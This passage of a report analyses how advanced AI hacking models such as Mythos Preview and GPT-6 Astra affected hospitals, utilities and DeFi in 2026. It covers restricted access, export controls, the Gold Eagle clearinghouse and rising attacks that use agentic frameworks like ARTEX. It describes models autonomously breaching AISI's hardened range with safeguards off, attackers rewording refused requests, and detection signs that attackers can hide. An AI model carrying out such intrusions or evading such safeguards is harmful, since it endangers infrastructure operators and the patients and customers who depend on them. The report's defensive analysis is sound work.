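An operator outside the program could still benefit if its suppliers were in it. If Microsoft used the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installed the next update would get the fix. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Its customers don't have to install anything when it repairs its servers.

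In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie expected Mythos Preview to do worst on specialized software, such as industrial control systems, medical device firmware, regional banking software and custom financial systems. They reasoned that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects. They warned that an attacker who knew the equipment well could still use the model against it by supplying the knowledge the model lacked. They wanted Anthropic to give access to control-system engineers and medical-device researchers, who could also supply that knowledge.

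Dragos, a company that protects industrial networks, began to fill this gap in June, when it joined Glasswing to search its own products for flaws. It noted that developers had built and tested most flaw-finding AI tools on ordinary IT systems. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* explains that the company's software monitors the networks that control power, water and gas, so a flaw in it could let an attacker into the defenses themselves. The company promised to share what it learned about the model's performance. But its products are only one part of a control network, and the makers of the controllers would have to search their own code.

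DeFi developers had the least to gain from other companies' repairs. Fixes to browsers and servers protect the systems around a smart contract, but the team that wrote the contract usually has to find the mistakes in it. Without access to Mythos Preview, that team had to rely on weaker models and human auditors.

### The argument over who went first

Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the largest software vendors. But they objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first, while the public would suffer the consequences of anything it missed. They asked for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers. Hospitals could have benefited from those measures without getting the model themselves.

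Hospital executives wanted a more direct role. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review that health systems "need to be at the table" with AI companies, and asked the companies to also include healthcare software vendors. Including vendors would probably have helped more hospitals, because a vendor can find and fix flaws in code that hundreds of hospitals use.

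Crypto writers feared that the program would divide their industry. *Project Glasswing*, a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz, calls the program a "cartel" and predicts a "two-tier" market, in which services without access to the best model look riskier to investors and insurers. Members did gain an advantage, but "cartel" is unfair because much of their work reaches outsiders as ordinary software updates. The post also exaggerates the model's speed. It says the model generates attack paths "in seconds", but the model's search of FreeBSD took hours.

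According to the same post, Coinbase's security chief, Philip Martin, said the company was in "close communication" with Anthropic, and Binance's security chief described evaluating the model. Yellow had reported that Binance was asking for access. These accounts are evidence that both exchanges were interested, but not that either had tested Mythos Preview. Neither the exchanges nor Anthropic seem to have publicly confirmed that Coinbase or Binance had access.

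Getting permission to use the model was a bigger obstacle than its price. Once members had used their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, the British government's test limit of 100 million tokens would cost at most $12,500. A medium-sized hospital could afford that, though it would also need people to check the findings.

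### Why Anthropic kept the group small

Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. Such safeguards are hard to build because attackers and defenders often make the same request. A program's maintainer and a thief may both ask the model to find a flaw in the program and prove that it is exploitable. A filter that refused all such requests would stop the thief but also block the maintainer.

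Anthropic also restricted access to gain time, since it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. This is a good reason to start with widely used software but a weaker one to leave out hospital suppliers, whose customers would face the same attackers when that time ran out.

Although access was limited to a small group, three unauthorized people got in through an outside vendor's systems in April, according to press reports summarized in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic revoked their access and reported no other problems with access controls.

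The technology analyst Carmi Levy later warned that admitting hundreds of organizations would give attackers more targets, according to ComplexDiscovery. Wider access does carry that risk, but the April incident began at a vendor, so it is a better argument for checking the security of everyone who handles the model than for excluding any particular industry.

### From 50 organizations to 200

At launch, Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, but its agreements limited what members could tell outsiders. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the company to reconsider. On May 18, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would let members share their findings more widely. A spokesperson said that members had asked for the confidentiality, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is plausible, since a company with an unfixed flaw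 has good reason to keep it secret. Under the new terms, a member could warn a hospital about a flaw in software they both used, but the hospital still couldn't use the model to run its own searches.

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water and health care, and each organization had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That standard favors large suppliers over the operators they serve. A town utility with 2,000 customers would never meet it, though the company that makes its control software might.

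Anthropic did not publish a full list of members. ComplexDiscovery repeats press reports that they included Samsung, two other South Korean technology companies, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. None of these is a hospital or a utility, but ComplexDiscovery writes that the model "now sits inside" power utilities, water authorities and hospitals. Anthropic had said only that the group covered those industries and that many of the new partners were vendors, so some of the "healthcare" members may be software companies.

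### Nineteen days in June

The administration interrupted this expansion ten days later. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version that blocked security work useful to attackers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners either model, and that Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking foreign connections.

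In *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) reports that some early members, including Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but that ENISA lost its access. Many security teams employ non-citizens, and a critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that "a blunt restriction can hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

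On June 26, the government let more than 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, but didn't explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company also faced the administration's controls, wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). An elected government has a better claim than a company to set such priorities, but choosing in secret does little to meet Schneier and Lie's demand for openness. The government relaxed the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Fortune, 2026).

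### Mythos 5 without direct access

In August, Anthropic partly solved the problem of attackers and defenders making the same requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model for one defined task and give the user only the result, such as a suggested patch. Users can't instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

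Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 immediately through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code. The tool lists each flaw with its severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic also said it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use, but it gave no date beyond "soon". It promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

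In the three sectors, this offer was most useful to organizations that write their own code. A DeFi team might be able to check a contract before launch without joining Glasswing. A hospital could check programs its own staff had written, but not the firmware in its medical scanners, which the manufacturer controls. For that, it would have to wait for the manufacturer to check the firmware or for one of its security suppliers to add the model.

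### CISA after the cuts

CISA, the American agency best placed to connect AI companies with hospitals and utilities, had lost much of its capacity before Mythos Preview appeared. Axios reported in April that CISA would normally have worked out how such a model could help infrastructure operators. But the administration had cut the agency's staff, funding and other resources, and proposed further cuts. The nominee for director had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. Anthropic briefed CISA on the model, but the agency declined to comment publicly.

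The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. In March, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the lawsuit. By July, Anthropic was still on a federal blacklist, but CISA and the National Security Agency were reportedly using Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses, according to CPO Magazine.

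That work may have made government systems safer, but it gave outside operators little they could use. CISA's clearest contribution to them was probably its June directive on ranking flaws, which private companies could copy. In August, the agency still had only an acting director, who called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

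### California's checklist

California gave its public agencies practical advice sooner. On April 28, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center published a bulletin for the state's public bodies and their partners, with actions in three stages:

- **Immediately:** turn on multi-factor authentication, change default passwords, secure administrators' accounts and remote access, take unnecessary administrative pages off the public internet, and confirm how to report an incident.
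- **Within 30 to 90 days:** patch critical flaws faster, divide networks into sections, improve software inventories, and review outside providers.
- **Later:** improve detection, create or hire a team to manage vulnerabilities, and help organizations with few resources.

This order suits a small public hospital or city water department better than POWER's eight actions, because it starts with protections that don't depend on a supplier's patch or an expensive platform. The center also recognized that public bodies often patch slowly because shutting down their systems can harm the public.

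The bulletin set no deadline for patching. The center offered alerts and a place to report incidents, but no money or access to the model. An agency with one overworked technician would have a sensible list of tasks but no extra help completing them.

### Washington talks to the utilities

Michael Coe, a vice president at APPA, the public power association, said federal officials had privately urged utility executives to talk with AI developers about how the new models would affect the industry. Coe supported using AI for defense, but told S&P Global (2026) that government and industry would have to produce and install fixes as quickly as AI found the flaws.

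These talks may have helped utilities prepare, but Coe described no fixes or tools that came from them. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, had warned in April that "engagement for engagement's sake" usually wastes time unless agencies turn it into policy. Utilities got more concrete help from APPA's Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, which the Energy Department funds. The program assesses the security of their IT and OT and helps them improve it, though an assessment can't fix flaws in a vendor's controller.

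President Trump's June 2 executive order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models "where appropriate", according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). No small hospital or utility seems to have said publicly that it got a model this way. The order also created a national clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury Department.

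### Gold Eagle

On July 14, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle with Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (White House, 2026). It was meant to keep organizations from searching the same software for flaws twice, confirm which reported flaws were real, and get the most urgent fixes to those who needed them.

Reports come in through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. If a researcher reports a flaw in an open-source component that many hospitals and utilities use, software at VINCE analyzes and ranks the report. Specialists at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the component's maintainers privately and arrange a fix. Gold Eagle can tell operators that the fix exists and how urgent it is, or suggest another protection for equipment they can't patch.

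Gold Eagle can't make anyone repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates, and that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day. The White House said Gold Eagle was already accepting reports, but it was still not available for public use by early August, according to *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins.

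Operators might also hesitate to report their own flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. A hospital could face the same problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Gold Eagle relied on legal protections for sharing security information, which Congress had extended only through September.

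A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found experts divided over whether the program was needed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Industry had launched several similar programs, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and the software company Chainguard's Athena. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thought the government still had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This is probably the best case for Gold Eagle, because intelligence agencies may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a small utility can't learn that by scanning its own computers.

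Katie Moussouris, who runs the security consultancy Luta Security, thought that removing duplicates and false reports could be valuable too. But she thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, and that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The roughly 1,650 duplicates that Patrick Garrity counted in Anthropic's ledger in the fall suggest that duplicates were a real problem and that Gold Eagle had not yet solved it.

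Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline so people could later tell whether the program had helped. The government doesn't seem to have published one, or a count of the flaws fixed through Gold Eagle. Operators may have benefited from fixes without knowing their source, but there is no public evidence that they got patches sooner.

Moussouris also worried that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. In November, a cyber incident hit the systems of FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident is not evidence of a breach at VINCE, which is at Carnegie Mellon. Meanwhile, the White House was reorganizing its cybersecurity staff after a change of leadership, which gave operators another reason to keep their direct contacts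 with suppliers.

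## Did the predicted attacks on infrastructure arrive?

The spring's warnings contained three predictions: other AI models would soon hack as well as Mythos Preview, attacks would become faster and more numerous, and some of them would cut off electricity or shut down hospitals. By early December 2026, at least one other American company had matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and British and American agencies were reporting many attacks that used AI, but there was much less evidence of physical disruption.

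### How quickly other models caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview by May. According to gentic.news, it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, so the three-point gap between the models means little.

In September, OpenAI began releasing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to all paying ChatGPT customers. Anthropic had expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's release began after about five.

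OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so customers don't get its full hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around this training, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again, but a whole break-in takes many requests, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

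### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in April. AISI also didn't plant a way in. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company that does secret commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with electricity.

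Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a test network with three separately managed groups of Windows computers, for office work, system management and research. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI gave the model one goal, to obtain the administrator's password for the research computers in the scrambled form that Windows stores, and no other guidance.

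| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. The two successful models guessed at how the network's defenses worked, ran experiments to check, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

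GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Some news coverage presented those five months as the time humans had needed to attack it, and contrasted them with the model's five hours.

The models also had several advantages that a real attacker might not. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI therefore treats the results as evidence of what the models can do once an attacker has a foothold. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored logins, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The computers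 had no patches from September or later, much like those of an organization that is behind on its updates.

Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a security team time to notice and respond, if the organization has one on duty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests that having defenders matters. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack but scored only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's models had the advantages described above.

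Even so, progress has been fast since April, when Mythos Preview took over a weaker network in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI calls the new results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on them.

AISI has tried only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the test can't show whether a Chinese or freely downloadable model has caught up. Health-ISAC forecast that Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview by May 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

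### A rise without a count

Attackers don't need the best model to benefit from AI. The clearest British account of recent attacks is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Since September, the agency had seen attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run hacking tools, study the results and choose the next step. Developers originally made these frameworks so that companies could test their own security.

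*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the increase largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organizations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents, but it didn't publish a count.

Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in discoveries. Both statements can be true, because attackers may have been using AI mostly against old weaknesses and exploiting few of the newly found flaws.

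American agencies described the same trend. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that "numerous incidents" had occurred by November at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way.

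On December 5, the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting organizations around the world since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) draws on the bureau's investigations and victims' reports. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the bureau, like the other two agencies, gave no incident count.

Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much the total number of attacks has grown. A rise in attacks that use AI could partly reflect existing criminals switching tools. Agencies may also be finding more of these attacks because they have learned what to look for. Still, the increase is probably real, because two governments reported it independently and it came soon after ARTEX, a popular framework, appeared in July.

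### How investigators recognize AI

Some of the evidence for AI's role is direct. According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX sometimes leave the word "artex" in file names or in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website. A burst of requests or several accounts created within seconds is weaker evidence, because an ordinary script could produce either. The FBI also looks for attackers quickly correcting failed requests and immediately using newly found passwords, which is better evidence of a program that adapts.

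An attacker can easily change the giveaway label, so investigators probably miss some cases. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that attackers may put more effort into hiding later ones.

ARTEX's developer took down the original in October after its misuse became public, but copies and a paid version remained, and the tool kept spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible online between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Security researchers run some of these pages, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers, but it does show how quickly the tool spread. This supports Health-ISAC's fear that hacking tools would circulate beyond anyone's control, though ARTEX is software for directing a model and not a model itself.

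The evidence that attacks have become faster is better than the evidence of how many there are. In a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That is faster than the AI-run ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated, although the FBI's cases stop at an earlier stage. The FBI also said that ARTEX let people with little technical skill attack many organizations at once.

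In April, WaterISAC told water companies to expect attacks at greater speed and scale, rather than new kinds of attack. CISA and the NCSC later reported that the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses. WaterISAC's forecast of more frequent urgent patches also looks right. Horne said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux's developers had patched more than a thousand kernel flaws in the previous month. WaterISAC had also said that attackers might try more zero-days, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw was new.

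### From break-ins to blackouts

American officials use "critical infrastructure" in these warnings to cover more than power stations. The FBI's December warning includes government and law enforcement under the term. Its November alert listed energy and health care among ten industries that ARTEX users had targeted.

A company can be targeted without suffering a break-in, let alone an outage. The November alert describes two campaigns. In one, thieves stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised a supplier and then tried to log in to more than 2,250 organizations connected with ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The second should worry a small hospital or utility more, because it needs its backups to recover, but the FBI described only attempted logins.

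The closest thing to a report of disruption came from Britain. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC said some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later use. "Downtime" could mean anything from a website going offline for an hour to a hospital losing its patient records. Some of it may have been accidental, since an AI agent can overload an old server by sending it many requests.

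Technology failures in the United States disrupted Microsoft's platforms and the systems of several federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's December warning. Officials blamed most of the failures on technical faults rather than attacks, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

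None of this confirms that attackers have used AI to cause a blackout, water failure or hospital shutdown, but it doesn't rule that out. The FBI named no victims in its December warning, and a hospital that loses its systems to ransomware may never learn whether the attackers used an AI agent.

The NCSC still seemed to expect the worst attacks later. The headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, is that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years". If the NCSC meant more serious attacks, this is consistent with the FBI's report that attackers had already targeted energy and health care.

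### Would good practice have been enough?

The NCSC said that organizations could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen by following established security practice. The statement is the best public support for the advice many hospitals and utilities heard in the spring, which was to work on login protection, inventories and patching before buying new AI products.

These basics still work against the methods the FBI described. The attackers' computers contained scripts that mapped organizations' websites, tested login pages and tried passwords against many accounts. Multi-factor authentication blocks most such logins, and an organization that has removed an old login page from the internet no longer has to defend it.

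Good practice also has to cover small mistakes. The FBI says AI-assisted attackers quickly combine minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. Suppose a hospital has left an old test website online. The site reveals the name of an account that has a weak password and permission to manage other accounts. A scanner might rate each problem as minor, but together they give an attacker control. The FBI therefore advises organizations to fix any flaw on a path to their critical systems, not only the most severe ones.

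It also recommends that organizations cut off stolen logins and isolate infected computers automatically, because a person may respond too slowly. This approach suits office accounts and laptops better than equipment that patients depend on.

The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks that the agency knows about, and noisy attacks on well-known weaknesses are easier to discover than well-hidden intrusions through unknown flaws. Some victims of "preventable" attacks may also have been unable to afford prevention or get a patch.

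Zero Energy gives a further reason for caution. AISI built it with many standard defenses, and the NCSC helped review the design, yet two models broke through in every attempt they finished. The setup error and the missing defenders may partly explain the gap between this result and the NCSC's reassurance. The criminals the NCSC observed may also have been using weaker models than those AISI tested. If so, the reassurance applies to the attackers of fall 2026 and could become outdated as stronger models spread. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC told all organizations to revisit their risk assessments, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus" for them all.

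### What a lack of disasters would mean

Even if no AI-assisted attack had caused a major outage by December, eight months would be a short time to judge by. If such attacks caused one large American blackout a year on average, at random times, an eight-month period would still pass without one about half the time. Eight months without a blackout would therefore be good evidence against monthly blackouts but weak evidence against yearly ones.

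Successful defense is the most encouraging explanation. If it were correct, utilities and hospitals should have records of many serious attempts that failed, and organizations with strong protections should have suffered fewer break-ins than similar ones without them. Faster patching is unlikely to be the main reason, because maintainers and companies were repairing flaws slowly, but login protection and separated networks may have stopped attackers anyway. To find out, an agency would need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones.

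Attackers may also have been able to cause damage and chosen not to. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals. Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a Massachusetts utility without cutting the power, and a similar group could use AI to enter more utilities and stay just as quiet. Investigators would then find intruders who had copied network diagrams or kept a way back in, but had changed nothing. The lack of damage would still be worrying, because a war could quickly lead those intruders to attack.

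Restraint is a less convincing explanation for hospitals, because criminals already shut down their systems for ransom. AI should therefore affect the number of hospital attacks sooner than the number of blackouts. If there are far more ransomware attacks on healthcare in 2026 than the 460 in 2025, that would support the spring's warnings, especially if investigators find that AI frameworks were used in the additional attacks. A similar number would count against the warnings, if hospitals reported attacks as consistently as before.

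Because of poor detection, investigators may know about an outage but not that AI was behind it, or they may not yet know that an intruder is in the network. In the second case, investigations in 2027 or later would reveal some break-ins that began in 2026. Searching a random sample of utilities and hospitals, including ones that don't suspect a break-in, would be a faster way to check.

The warnings may also have been exaggerated, at least about physical damage. A model can be excellent at breaking into Windows networks without being able to damage a turbine, and the plant's safety systems may prevent the damage. Tests on realistic industrial networks, with active defenders and working safety equipment, could help settle this. It would also be evidence of exaggeration if poorly defended utilities kept the power on for several years while criminals had unrestricted use of models as good as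 Mythos Preview. But by December 2026, strong models had been on general sale for only about three months, with safeguards against this use.
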